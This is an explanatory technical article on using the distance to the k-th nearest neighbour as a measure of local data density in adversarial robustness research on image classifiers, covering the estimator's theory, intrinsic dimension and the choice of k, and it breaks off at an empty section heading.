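# Nearest-neighbour distance as a measure of local data density in adversarial robustness analysis

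## What is being measured, and why might it matter for adversarial examples?

The k-th nearest-neighbour distance of a data point is the distance from that point to the k-th closest other point in a dataset. It is short where data are plentiful and long where they are scarce, so sorting the points by it orders them roughly by density, without needing a formula for the underlying distribution. Researchers in adversarial robustness, the study of how machine-learning models behave when someone tampers with their inputs, have used this ordering to look for inputs that are easy to attack. They have also used it to estimate how robust any classifier could be on a given dataset. Most of their experiments use image classifiers.

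### Images as points

A digital image is a list of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as deer, dogs and ships, has 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the image consists of 3,072 numbers. With these numbers as coordinates, the image is a single point, or vector, in a space of 3,072 dimensions. An image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in grey, is a point in 784 dimensions. Distance in these spaces works much as it does in three dimensions, with more coordinates to compare.

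The l1, l2 and l-infinity distances are all common. For example, the coordinates of the points (4, 1, 7) and (5, 3, 5) differ by 1, 2 and 2. The l1 distance is the sum of these differences, which is 5. The l2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of 1 + 4 + 4, which is 3. The l-infinity distance is the largest difference, which is 2.

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to each vector. A neural network does this by computing a score for every class, and the label is the class with the highest score. The decision boundary between two classes is the set of points where their scores are equal, written f_i(x) = f_j(x) in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026). A point's margin is its distance to the nearest place where the label changes. Nobody can compute the margin exactly for a deep network, so researchers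 search for a nearby point with a different label. The distance to that point is an upper bound on the margin.

Paiton and colleagues searched for the decision boundary around 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images. They looked for the closest boundary point, then for the closest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on through fifty directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, so the boundary is close to these images in many directions.

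### Adversarial examples and the attacker's budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, although a human would still recognise it. The usual illustration, also used in *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn et al., 2023), is a stop sign with a few small alterations that make a classifier label it a speed-limit sign. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes these attacks as "evasion" because they happen after training and change only the input. It traces early instances to 1988 and to the spam filters of 2004. In 2013, two groups independently found an effective way to produce adversarial examples by gradient optimisation, against both linear models and neural networks.

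An attacker who knows the network's internals computes which small change to each pixel would raise the network's error fastest, takes a step in that direction, and repeats. Projected gradient descent, the standard version of this attack, pulls the image back after every step so that the total change stays within a fixed limit.

That limit is called the perturbation budget, usually written epsilon, and its meaning depends on the distance used. The common choice for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in l-infinity. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, or from 0 to 1 after rescaling, so the attacker may move all 3,072 numbers in the image up or down by as much as eight steps out of 255 at once. An l2 budget caps the Euclidean length of the whole change. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) converts between the two with a rule that roughly equates the volumes of the allowed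 regions. On CIFAR-10, the rule pairs 8/255 in l-infinity with about 0.98 in l2. An attacker could use the whole l2 budget to drive a single colour value almost from zero to full, which the l-infinity budget forbids. Spread evenly, the same l2 budget allows a change of about four and a half steps in every number.

This kind of budget is a convention that makes experiments comparable, and real attackers don't have to stay within it. NIST describes a case in which people evaded a commercial phishing detector by cropping, masking and blurring images, without using optimisation.

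A correctly classified input has an adversarial example within the budget epsilon when its margin, measured in the same metric, is smaller than epsilon. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs for which an attack finds such an example. A weak attack will miss some, so the measured rate can understate the model's vulnerability.

The best-known defence is adversarial training, which means training a network on attacked versions of its own training examples. In the form that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, studied, it solves two nested problems:

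$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

The inner part searches for the change δ, within the budget, that most increases the loss L on example x with label y. The outer part adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce that loss. Adversarial training does move boundaries farther away. In the experiment with fifty directions, the changes needed to reach the boundary became visible at around the twentieth direction for an adversarially trained network, and only beyond the fiftieth for an ordinary one. But the protection is uneven. Zhang and colleagues reported that on MNIST the best attacks then available cut an adversarially trained network's accuracy from about 98% to 88%, while on CIFAR-10 a plain twenty-step attack cut it from 87% to below 50%.

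### The distance to the k-th neighbour

Local density is the probability that the data distribution places around a point, per unit of volume. We don't know the distribution of photographs and have only a sample from it, so we use the distance between neighbouring points to estimate density. Here, r_k(x) is the distance from x to the k-th closest other point in a reference dataset.

Six points on a line, at 0, 4, 6, 9, 19 and 31, are enough to show how the measure works with k = 2.

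| Point | Distance to nearest other point | Distance to second nearest (r_2) | Rank, densest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 9 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 19 | 10 | 12 | 5 |
| 31 | 12 | 22 | 6 |

The ranking matches what we see when we look at the points, since the point at 6 is in the middle of a cluster and the point at 31 is isolated.

The word "other" in the definition matters because every point is at distance zero from itself, so a program that searches the whole dataset will return each point as its own nearest neighbour. A search with k = 2 then gives the middle column of the table, where the points at 4 and 6 tie. This problem does not arise when the reference dataset does not contain x, as when one measures a test image against the training images.

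Using the measure requires choosing k, a distance and a space. Mahloujifar and colleagues ranked images by the l1 distance between raw pixel values, with k = 50. Zhang and colleagues used a similar measure, the average l2 distance to the five nearest training images, but computed it in feature space, where each image is represented by a network's internal outputs, the numbers it computes on the way to its decision.

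Computing r_k doesn't use labels, so a point with a small r_k has close neighbours, but they may belong to another class. *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that nearest neighbours in feature space often belong to another class, even after adversarial training.

The k in r_k sets which neighbour we measure the distance to. It is different from the k in a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the majority label among its k closest labelled examples. Results about one do not carry over to the other. For example, Xiong and colleagues cite a proof that the k needed for a robust nearest-neighbour classifier grows with the number of dimensions and samples, and can be too large to use in practice, but this is not an argument against ranking images by density with k = 50.

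### Why sparse regions might be weak spots

The link between neighbour distance and adversarial examples starts out as a guess. Training uses examples to place the decision boundary. If the boundary is badly placed in a region with many examples, it misclassifies some of them and training corrects it. In a region with few examples, it can run almost anywhere with little effect on the training loss, including right beside an input that turns up later. Xiong and colleagues call it intuitive that a low-density region does not hold enough samples to characterise it accurately.

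Zhang and colleagues argue more specifically that adversarial training, even if it worked perfectly, would make a network robust only near the training examples. The network may correctly label a test image far from all of them but have no protection against small changes to that image. The researchers propose this as the reason the same procedure did well on MNIST and poorly on CIFAR-10, whose images vary in more independent ways, so that any practical number of training examples leaves more gaps. "Sparse" here describes the training sample, in which an ordinary kind of image can be rare by chance.

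This explanation is reasonable, but it could be wrong. In the six-point example, suppose that 0, 4 and 6 belong to one class and 9, 19 and 31 to the other, with the boundary at 7.5, halfway between the two closest opposing points. The point at 6 has the highest local density but a margin of only 1.5, while the most isolated point, at 31, has a margin of 23.5. Here the points in the dense region are more vulnerable because that region is where the classes meet. An isolated point can be far from the other class as well as from its own.

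Trained networks are much more complicated than a single cut on a line, and the boundaries that Paiton and colleagues mapped run close to photographs in many directions, wherever the neighbouring photographs lie. So the toy example does not refute the hypothesis, but it does show that the hypothesis is a claim about how networks behave, which only experiments can settle.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

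To test whether natural points in sparse regions are easier to attack, one can measure r_k for a set of unaltered inputs, attack them all, and check whether the success rate rises with r_k. The "blind-spot" images of Zhang and colleagues are examples of such points. They are valid images that a human recognises and the network classifies correctly, but they lie in parts of the space that the training data cover thinly. Zhang and colleagues claim that adversarial examples lie very close to these images, not that the images are themselves adversarial.

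**Do adversarial examples themselves land in sparse regions?** This question requires measuring density around the altered input, after the attack. *USAD* (2026), which is about detecting attacks, starts from the observation that adversarial examples typically lie slightly off the clean data in feature space, with altered neighbourhoods. That could be true of every attack, including those that start from the densest region of the dataset, so it is not evidence that sparse starting points are more vulnerable. Knowing where attacks end up might help a defender detect them, whereas knowing which clean inputs are fragile would show the defender where more training data might help.

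Xiong and colleagues do not distinguish between the density around an attack's starting image and the density around the adversarial image it produces. They use one statement, that adversarial examples are common in low-density regions, to cover both an attack that picks its starting images from such regions and a defence that checks whether an incoming image lies in one.

**Where would unavoidable errors do least harm?** This question doesn't involve a trained network. Suppose that any classifier must get some minimum share of inputs wrong, and call those inputs its error region. An attacker succeeds on every input within epsilon of that region. On the line, let the classifier be wrong at exactly one of the six points, so that its ordinary error rate is one in six wherever the error is, and let epsilon be 3. If the error is at 6, the attacker can also push the points at 4 and 9 into it,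 and so succeeds on three of the six inputs. If the error is at 31, no other point is within reach, and the attacker succeeds on only one.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews proofs that every imperfect classifier must have adversarial examples on some strongly concentrated distributions. In these distributions, almost all points lie close to any error region of noticeable size. The paper also cites later work showing that adversarial examples are avoidable when the data of each class are localised enough. Mahloujifar and colleagues wanted to know how much this concentration affects real image datasets, and they used r_k to find the dense clusters that a harmless error region should avoid.

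In that third setting, mistakes are best placed in sparse regions. A classifier built on that principle would be deliberately weakest at points far from their neighbours, and would be more robust overall as a result. But we can't infer from this possibility whether the networks people actually train are weak in the same places.

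## Why does the distance to the k-th neighbour track density?

If the probability density f hardly changes inside a small ball of radius r around a point x, a randomly drawn point lands in the ball with probability about f(x) times the ball's volume. In d dimensions this volume is c_d r^d, where c_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1. For example, c_d is 2 on a line, where the ball is an interval, and π in the plane.

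Now draw n points from the distribution and let the ball grow until it reaches the k-th closest of them. Its radius is then r_k(x), and it holds k of the n points. The share k/n should be close to the probability of landing in the ball, so k/n ≈ f(x) c_d r_k(x)^d. Solving for the density gives

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{k}{n\, c_d\, r_k(x)^d}$$

The k-nearest-neighbour density estimator calculates density from the distance to the k-th neighbour. With 1,000 points in the plane and k = 10, a point whose tenth neighbour is 0.1 away has an estimated density of 10 / (1000 × π × 0.01), or about 0.32. If the tenth neighbour is 0.2 away, the estimate is about 0.08. Doubling the distance quadruples the area that holds the same ten points, so the estimated density falls to a quarter.

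Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry (1965) proposed the estimator in *A Nonparametric Estimate of a Multivariate Density Function*. They were working on how to assign observations to groups without assuming a formula for each group's distribution. Their method fixes the number of points and finds how large a neighbourhood must be to contain them, whereas most earlier methods counted the points in a neighbourhood of fixed size.

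The share k/n is only an estimate of the probability inside the ball. Over repeated samples, that probability follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1 for any density f, and its mean is k/(n + 1). For k = 10 and n = 1,000, its standard deviation is about 31% of the mean. In *Analysis of KNN Density Estimation*, Zhao and Lai (2020) replace k with k − 1, which makes the estimate correct on average when the density is constant inside the ball. Even then, their variance formula gives a typical error of about 35% for this example, so the 0.32 above is a rough figure.

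### Sorting needs only the distance

All points in a dataset share the same n, k and d, so the density estimate is a constant divided by r_k^d. Sorting points from shortest to longest r_k therefore sorts them from highest to lowest estimated density.

On the six-point line from the previous section, the values of r_2 in order are 3, 4, 5, 6, 12 and 22. Each point has five others around it, so the formula becomes 2 / (5 × 2 × r_2), and the estimated densities are 0.067, 0.050, 0.040, 0.033, 0.017 and 0.009. The estimated density falls as r_2 rises, so r_2 alone is enough to rank the points by density.

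The ranking of points by density is the same whichever version of the formula is used. An early report version of the 1965 paper has k/(n + 1) where others have k/n or (k − 1)/n. The ranking also doesn't depend on c_d, or require knowing d. Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry remark that any other metric would serve as well as the Euclidean one. A different metric changes the shape of the ball, and so may change which points rank as dense, but r_k still ranks points by the density estimated with balls of that shape.

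This equivalence holds between r_k and the *estimated* density, and the true densities can be in a different order by chance. Suppose the density at x is twice the density at y, the two points are far apart, and the density is constant near each. With k = 10 and a large sample, the Beta distribution implies that y will still have the shorter r_k about 6.5% of the time. This figure is the same in any number of dimensions d, because the order is wrong only when the ball around y holds less than half the probability of the ball around x, and the distribution of those probabilities doesn't depend on d.

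### Why the density values are unusable

The density estimate depends very strongly on the dimension d. Suppose one CIFAR-10 image's k-th neighbour is 10% farther away than another's. With d = 3072, one dimension for each colour value, the first image's estimated density is lower by a factor of 1.1^3072, or about 10^127. With d = 20, the factor is about 7.

For photographs, the right d is the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent directions in which the data vary near a point. Counting pixels overstates how freely images vary. One standard test collection has 698 pictures of a sculpted face, each with 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 coordinates. The pictures differ only in two camera angles and the direction of the light, so three numbers can describe any of them. They lie on a curved three-dimensional surface inside the 4,096-dimensional space.

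For data on such a surface, the d in the formula should be the intrinsic dimension, because a small ball around x contains only a nearly flat patch of the surface. "Density" then means probability per unit of volume on the surface, because the surface has zero 3,072-dimensional volume and so the data has no density in that space. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues, 2026) supports this use of the formula. It proves that if the surface is smooth and the density on it stays between two positive constants, then as the sample grows, the data near each point x looks more and more like points scattered at random at a constant rate f(x).

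Neighbour distances also give an estimate of the intrinsic dimension d. If we apply the formula to the same point with its j-th and k-th neighbours and divide the two results, the density cancels, leaving k/j ≈ (r_k / r_j)^d. In the plane, the tenth neighbour should be about 41% farther away than the fifth. If it is only 3.5% farther, d is about 20.

Pope, Zhu and colleagues averaged a refined version of this calculation over whole datasets, using 3 to 20 neighbours, in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021).

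| Dataset | Coordinates per image | Estimated intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 to 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 to 26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 to 43 |

Pope and colleagues checked the method on images of dogs that they made with an image generator, letting only ten of its 128 input numbers vary. The estimates settled around ten.

These figures are probably too low. When Ong and colleagues sampled 2,500 points from spheres of 10 to 40 dimensions, three common neighbour-based estimators underestimated the dimension, by more as it increased. One of the three was the maximum-likelihood method, the family that Pope and colleagues' estimator belongs to. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) gives the usual explanation that in many dimensions even the nearest neighbours are so far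 away that the neighbourhood spans a sizable part of the dataset and is no longer local.

Different estimators can also give different results on the same data. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight estimators to the 6,742 MNIST images of the digit 1, which researchers believe have an intrinsic dimension between 8 and 11. Seven estimates were between about 8 and 15, and the eighth was 85.

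This uncertainty about d makes the density values unusable. If one CIFAR-10 image has an r_k twice as long as another's, the formula gives it a density about 8,000 times lower with d = 13 and about 67 million times lower with d = 26. The two images have the same order by density in both cases.

Some methods use the density values themselves. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for inputs that a network has probably misclassified. It estimates a separate density for each class from the network's internal outputs and compares the predicted class's density with that of its closest rival. The ratio of two such densities is a ratio of distances raised to the power d, so with 512 dimensions, a 1% difference in distance would change it by a factor of about 160. Methods that only sort images by r_k avoid this sensitivity.

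The equivalence of the two rankings assumes that d is the same for every point, and it may not be. In one experiment on MNIST, Ong and colleagues used a range of dimensions from 13 to 31 because the estimates for the ten digits fell within it. Densities on a 13-dimensional surface and a 31-dimensional surface have different units, so they can't be compared. We can still sort the points by r_k, but the order may depend on k.

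For example, suppose a point on a line has on average 20r neighbours within a distance r, and a point on a plane has 100r². The second neighbour is about 0.10 away on the line and 0.14 away on the plane, so the line looks denser. The tenth neighbour is about 0.50 away on the line and 0.32 away on the plane, so the plane looks denser.

### What the theory proves about convergence

Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry proved that the estimate converges to the true density at any point where the density is positive and continuous, provided that k and n grow without limit while k/n shrinks to zero. Increasing k reduces random variation in the estimate, while the falling k/n shrinks the ball until the density inside it is nearly constant.

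Zhao and Lai worked out how fast this happens. They measured the difference between the estimated and the true density at each point and added it up over the whole space. This total is called the l1 error (it has nothing to do with the l1 distance between images). For a density that is confined to a bounded region, doesn't change too abruptly and never comes close to zero there, the expected error is at most a constant times

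$$\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{1/d} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

The k/n term comes from the size of the ball, and the other term comes from chance. If k grows at the best rate, the error shrinks like n^(−1/(d+2)), and no other method can guarantee a faster rate for all densities of this kind. Halving the error then takes 16 times as many points in the plane and about four million times as many in 20 dimensions, so the convergence guarantee is of little practical use for image data.

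However large the sample is, the estimate is also too low near the edge of the region that contains the data, because part of the ball extends into empty space. Zhao and Lai show that the largest error doesn't shrink to zero, and that no estimator can prevent this without knowing where the edge is. The l1 error still converges because the affected zone gets thinner as the sample grows. But in high dimensions even a thin zone holds most of the data. In a 20-dimensional cube, 88% of the volume lies within 5% of the cube's width of a face.

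The estimate also goes wrong in the tails of a distribution that has no edge, such as the normal distribution. The k-th neighbour of a point in the tail is far away, so the ball reaches back to where the density is much higher, and the estimate is too high. Zhao and Lai point out that the estimated density falls off so slowly in the tails that it adds up to infinity instead of 1. The l1 error is therefore infinite for any sample size. They fix this by capping the radius. Where r_k exceeds the cap, their estimator counts the points within the capped distance instead.

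For ranking isolated points, the distance to the k-th neighbour works better without a cap on the radius. Suppose we have 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution and set k = 10. The tenth-largest draw will be around 2.33. For a new input at 4, the distance to the tenth-nearest draw, r_10, is therefore about 1.67, and the estimated density is about 0.0030, some 22 times the true value. For a new input at 5, r_10 is about 2.67 and the estimate is 0.0019, more than a thousand times too high. Both estimates are very inaccurate, but their order is correct because the true density is lower at 5. With the radius capped at 0.5, there would probably be no draws within range of either input, so the two would tie.

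### When all distances look alike

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, raised a more basic worry about high dimensions. Let D be the distance between a random query point and a random data point in m dimensions. They proved that if, for some fixed positive power p,

$$\lim_{m\to\infty}\operatorname{Var}\left(\frac{D^{\,p}}{\mathbb{E}[D^{\,p}]}\right) = 0$$

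then for a fixed number of data points, the distance from the query to the farthest one becomes almost the same as the distance to the nearest. This is called distance concentration. The condition requires the distances to vary less and less in proportion to their average size.

Independent coordinates satisfy the condition because the squared l2 distance between two points is then a sum of m independent terms, which grows faster with m than its random variation does. For example, if each of the 3,072 numbers in an image is an independent random value between 0 and 1, the distance between two such images is typically about 22.6, give or take 1%.

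Coordinates that depend on each other can also satisfy the condition. Beyer and colleagues constructed data in which all the coordinates are correlated, and in simulations the distances concentrated almost as quickly as with independent coordinates. The condition fails when the data have few real degrees of freedom. Points on a diagonal line behave like one-dimensional data however many coordinates they have, and points on a plane like two-dimensional data. Neighbours also remain meaningful when the data form tight clusters and the query falls inside one.

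In a simulation with a million uniformly random points, the farthest point was around ten million times as far as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20 dimensions. The estimated intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 is in that range, so we should expect its distances to be fairly concentrated but not identical. Beyer and colleagues also tested about 13,500 real images, each summarised by 64 numbers describing its colours. For half of the queries, at least half of the dataset lay within three times the distance to the tenth neighbour.

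Their theorem compares the distances from one query to many points, while a density ranking compares the r_k of many different points. Concentration doesn't necessarily spoil the ranking, because the one-in-fifteen chance of a wrong order is the same in any number of dimensions. But that calculation assumes a constant density inside each ball, and the differences in r_k caused by density shrink as the number of dimensions grows. A point with half the density of another has an r_k that is 41% longer in the plane, 3.5% longer in 20 dimensions and 0.02% longer in 3,072. In high dimensions, anything else that changes distances by a few per cent can therefore outweigh density.

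An image's position relative to the centre of the data can change r_k even when the density stays the same. In the earlier example of images made of random numbers between 0 and 1, the density is the same everywhere in the cube of possible images. Random images are about 22.6 away from each other. A uniform mid-grey image, at the centre of the cube, is only about 16 away from a typical random image, while an image made only of zeros and ones, at a corner, is about 32 away. Sorting by r_k would therefore rank the grey image as the densest and the corner image as the sparsest, although all three have the same density. This is an extreme form of the edge problem from the convergence theory, because every ball large enough to contain a neighbour extends outside the cube.

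The grey image is also an example of a hub, a point that is among the k nearest neighbours of unusually many other points. On average, a point is among the k nearest neighbours of k others, but in high dimensions these counts tend to become very uneven, an effect called hubness. A few points near the centre have huge counts, and many points have a count of zero. If we add the grey image to a collection of random images, it becomes the nearest neighbour of nearly all of them, and r_1 then measures little more than each image's distance from the centre. A single hub hardly affects r_50, although fifty hubs would affect it noticeably.

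Photographs have a lower intrinsic dimension than random pixels, which should make both effects milder. Still, Huang and colleagues note that images with different contrast lie at different distances from the average image, which changes the neighbour statistics. They created data with a known dimension of 70 and gave the points widely differing amplitudes, which is roughly what contrast does to images. An estimator that combines neighbour distances with the angles between neighbours gave a dimension of 23, and 72 after they divided out the amplitudes. So when an image has a large r_k in pixel space, one should check whether it is a rare kind of image or just a high-contrast one.

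### Fixing the radius instead of the count

The main alternative is kernel density estimation, which places a small bump, the kernel, on every data point and adds up the heights of the bumps at x. In its simplest form, it counts the points within a fixed radius h of x and divides by n times the volume of the ball of that radius. The nearest-neighbour method instead fixes the count at k and lets the radius vary.

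A fixed radius works badly for isolated points. On the six-point line with h = 5, the point at 4 has three others within that radius, but the points at 19 and 31 have none. Both get an estimate of zero, which doesn't show which is more isolated. Their r_2 values, 12 and 22, do. A bell-shaped kernel, which never reaches zero, would also give the two points different estimates, but the estimate for an isolated point would then depend mostly on the one or two points closest to it.

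It is less clear whether the nearest-neighbour or the kernel method estimates density more accurately. Older analyses favoured kernels for heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are fairly common. Zhao and Lai reach the opposite conclusion for their capped estimator, assuming that the density curve flattens out as it approaches zero, as it does for many common distributions. The nearest-neighbour method uses larger balls in the tails, so it has more systematic error there but less random error. In Zhao and Lai's simulations, it did slightly worse than the kernel method on the Cauchy distribution, a standard heavy-tailed example, but clearly better on a distribution with an even heavier tail.

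In high dimensions, it is very hard to choose a radius h because distances concentrate around one value. Almost all distances between the random images are close to 22.6, so a typical image has no others within h = 21 and nearly all of them within h = 24. The nearest-neighbour method avoids this abrupt change because it fixes k and lets the radius vary.

Zhang and colleagues had this kind of difficulty in their study of adversarial training. They report that kernel density estimation worked poorly on a network's internal features, and they blame the number of dimensions, which is still in the hundreds or thousands. They give no figures for this, so we don't know how badly the method failed or whether a better choice of radius would have helped. They switched to the average distance to the nearest training images. That average could order some points differently from r_k, but each distance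 in it shrinks as density rises, for the reason given above.

They did use kernels for a different task, comparing the training set as a whole with the test set. They first compressed the features to a few dimensions with t-SNE, a technique for visualising high-dimensional data, and warned that the result was only a rough characterisation.

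## How does the choice of k change the ranking?

A small k makes the ranking noisy, because the distance depends heavily on where a few points happened to fall. A larger k averages out this chance variation (variance), but it also widens the ball around each point until it takes in regions with a different density, which introduces error (bias).

### Variance and bias

When the density is constant inside the ball, the probability mass in the ball varies between samples by about 1/√k of its average, or 45% at k = 5 and 14% at k = 50. The relative error of the density estimate is similar, but somewhat larger when k is small. Zhao and Lai's variance formula gives 58% at k = 5 and 14% at k = 50.

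A noisier estimate puts more pairs of points in the wrong order. In the previous section's example of two distant points, one with twice the density of the other, the sparser point had the shorter r_10 about 6.5% of the time. This error rate depends strongly on k.

| k | Chance that the sparser point ranks as the denser |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 6.5% |
| 50 | 0.03% |

On these figures, we should make k as large as possible, but they depend on the density being constant inside each ball, which becomes less plausible as the ball grows. *On Estimating Non-uniform Density Distributions using N Nearest Neighbors* (2013) points out that the method estimates the average density inside the ball rather than the density at its centre, and that the resulting bias increases with the number of neighbours.

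Suppose we draw 50,000 points from a standard normal distribution in the plane and estimate the density at its peak. With k = 50, the random error is 14% and the estimate is on average 0.05% too low. With k = 1,360, the random error is 2.7% and the estimate is on average 1.4% too low. With k = 25,000, there is almost no random error, but the ball containing the k nearest points reaches so far into the less dense area around the peak that the estimate is 28% too low.

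The best k therefore grows with the sample, and we can work out how fast. If the density is smooth, it rises on one side of x about as much as it falls on the other, and these changes cancel in the average over the ball. The curvature of the density doesn't cancel, and it adds an error proportional to the squared radius. Since r_k is roughly proportional to (k/n)^(1/d), the bias grows like (k/n)^(2/d), while the random error shrinks like 1/√k. Setting the two equal gives

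$$\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{2/d} = k^{-1/2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad k = n^{4/(d+4)}$$

Zhao and Lai obtain this rate for smooth densities. For densities that may have kinks, their rate is the slower n^(2/(d+2)), because the changes in density on opposite sides of a point need not cancel.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. For that n, the smooth-density formula gives a k of about 1,360 if d = 2 and about 6 if d = 20. The formula gives only the rate at which k should grow and leaves out all constants, so the 6 is not a recommendation. If we instead choose the k that minimises the sum of the two error terms, rather than the k that makes them equal, we get about 855 for d = 2 and 89 for d = 20. The growth rate is the same, but k is almost fifteen times as large in 20 dimensions. We therefore can't use the theory to decide whether 5 or 50 is the better choice for photographs.

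In 20 dimensions, doubling the density shortens r_k, the distance to the kth nearest neighbour, by only 3.4%. The random variation in r_k is about 1/(d√k) in d dimensions, or 2.2% at k = 5 and 0.7% at k = 50, so chance can easily hide a twofold difference in density at k = 5. Raising k from 5 to 50 makes the ball containing the k neighbours only 12% wider, whereas in two dimensions the ball would become more than three times as wide. If the density changes little over that extra 12%, k = 50 gives the more reliable ranking.

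### Duplicates, small clusters and mixed dimensions

The density can also change abruptly close to a point, and then the choice of k decides what the ranking measures.

Among the six points from the first section, at 0, 4, 6, 9, 19 and 31, the point at 31 was the most isolated. If we add a near-copy of it at 31.1, its r_1 falls to 0.1, so with k = 1 the two copies rank as the densest points. With k = 2 the point at 31 ties with the one at 19, and with k = 3 both copies are back at the bottom of the ranking. Each near-duplicate of a point takes up one of its k nearest neighbours, so r_k becomes roughly what r_(k−1) would be without the duplicate. The effect on the ranking is large at k = 1 but has almost disappeared by k = 50.

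One could remove duplicates beforehand. Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes (2023), in *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data*, removed them from 52 data tables because many detection methods can't handle repeated rows. In one table this left 35,421 of about 619,000 rows. Removing that many rows changes the density itself, since a value that occurs a thousand times really is common. The case for removal is stronger for photographs, because two identical files are usually one picture saved twice. Near-duplicates are harder to find, because a slightly different crop changes most of the pixel values.

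Suppose a dataset contains 20 photographs of one ship, taken seconds apart. Each is at distance 1 from the other 19 and at distance 10 from the next few dozen images. An ordinary image in the same dataset has r_5 = 4 and r_50 = 4.5. The ship photographs look much denser than the ordinary image at k = 5, where their r_k is 1, but much sparser at k = 50, where it is 10. Their r_k jumps from 1 to 10 between k = 19 and k = 20 because each photograph has only 19 neighbours showing the same ship.

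Both rankings are correct at their own scale. A small k is suitable for checking whether a network had any training examples close to a given image, since 19 of them might be enough. To find common kinds of image, k should be larger than any group too small to count as common. Bouman and colleagues describe the same problem in outlier detection, where a few similar outliers can mask each other by forming a cluster.

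The previous section showed that a point on a line and a point on a plane can swap places in the ranking as k grows. To find the k at which they swap, suppose the line has 100 points per unit of length and the plane has 1,000 per unit of area. Then r_k, the distance to the kth nearest neighbour, is about k/200 on the line and √(k/(1000π)) on the plane.

| k | r_k on the line | r_k on the plane | Ranked as denser |
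|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.040 | Line |
| 12 | 0.060 | 0.062 | Line |
| 13 | 0.065 | 0.064 | Plane |
| 50 | 0.250 | 0.126 | Plane |

The order changes as k passes about 13, although the density is perfectly constant in both places.

Something similar could happen with the ten MNIST digits, for which Ong and colleagues used 13 to 31 dimensions. Between k = 5 and k = 50, r_k grows by about 19% on a 13-dimensional surface but only 8% on a 31-dimensional one. Two images with the same r_5, one on each surface, would differ by about 11% in r_50. Doubling the density would change r_50 by less than that on either surface. Raising k should therefore push the digits that vary in fewer ways towards the sparse end of the ranking.

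### The k-th distance or the mean of the first k

The distance to the k-th neighbour ignores how far away the other k − 1 are. Many researchers average all k distances instead, a variant that *A Probabilistic Transformation of Distance-Based Outliers* (2023) traces to Angiulli and Pizzuti in 2002. Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo (2019), in *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection*, treat both as special cases of one formula:

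$$\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i(x)^{q}\right)^{1/q}$$

When q = 1, the formula gives the mean. As q grows, the longest distance increasingly dominates the sum, and the result approaches r_k.

If the density is constant around x, the mean distance to the k nearest neighbours is on average d/(d+1) times r_k, the distance to the kth neighbour, or about 95% of it in 20 dimensions. The two scores then give the same ranking apart from random variation. In this case r_k is the better score, because once we know the radius of the ball that holds k points, the positions of the points inside it add no information about the density. The mean can do better only when the density varies, because it gives some weight to the closest neighbours.

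In the ship example, r_k switches from indicating a dense neighbourhood to indicating a sparse one at k = 20. The mean of the first k distances still includes the 19 short ones, so it rises gradually and exceeds the mean for an ordinary image only at k = 30. In this respect, using the mean is a little like using r_k with a smaller k.

Near-duplicates affect the mean distance much more than they affect r_5. With k = 5, one near-copy replaces one of the five distances with almost zero, which lowers the mean by about a fifth. In 20 dimensions, density would have to increase nearly 90-fold to shorten the distances that much. The same copy shortens r_5 by only about 1%. Zhang and colleagues used the mean with k = 5, so their measure would make a test image with a single near-copy among the training images look far better covered than it is.

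The k-th distance and the mean distance perform about equally well overall on outlier-detection benchmarks, which contain labelled anomalies. Bouman and colleagues found an average AUC of 0.769 for the k-th distance and 0.766 for the mean. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal point, so guessing would give 0.5.

Splitting the datasets by type widened the gap. On 12 datasets where the anomalies seemed sparse only compared with nearby points, the mean did better, with 0.740 against 0.722. On the rest, where they were sparse compared with the whole dataset, the k-th distance did better, with 0.785 against 0.774. This fits the idea that the mean is the more local score.

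Gu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on 23 real datasets. On six others, which had between 30 and 4,970 coordinates, the mean always had the higher AUC, but only by 0.002 to 0.034. The comparison on these six used only one choice of k, 3% of the sample size, which would be 1,500 for the CIFAR-10 training set.

### What happens when researchers vary k

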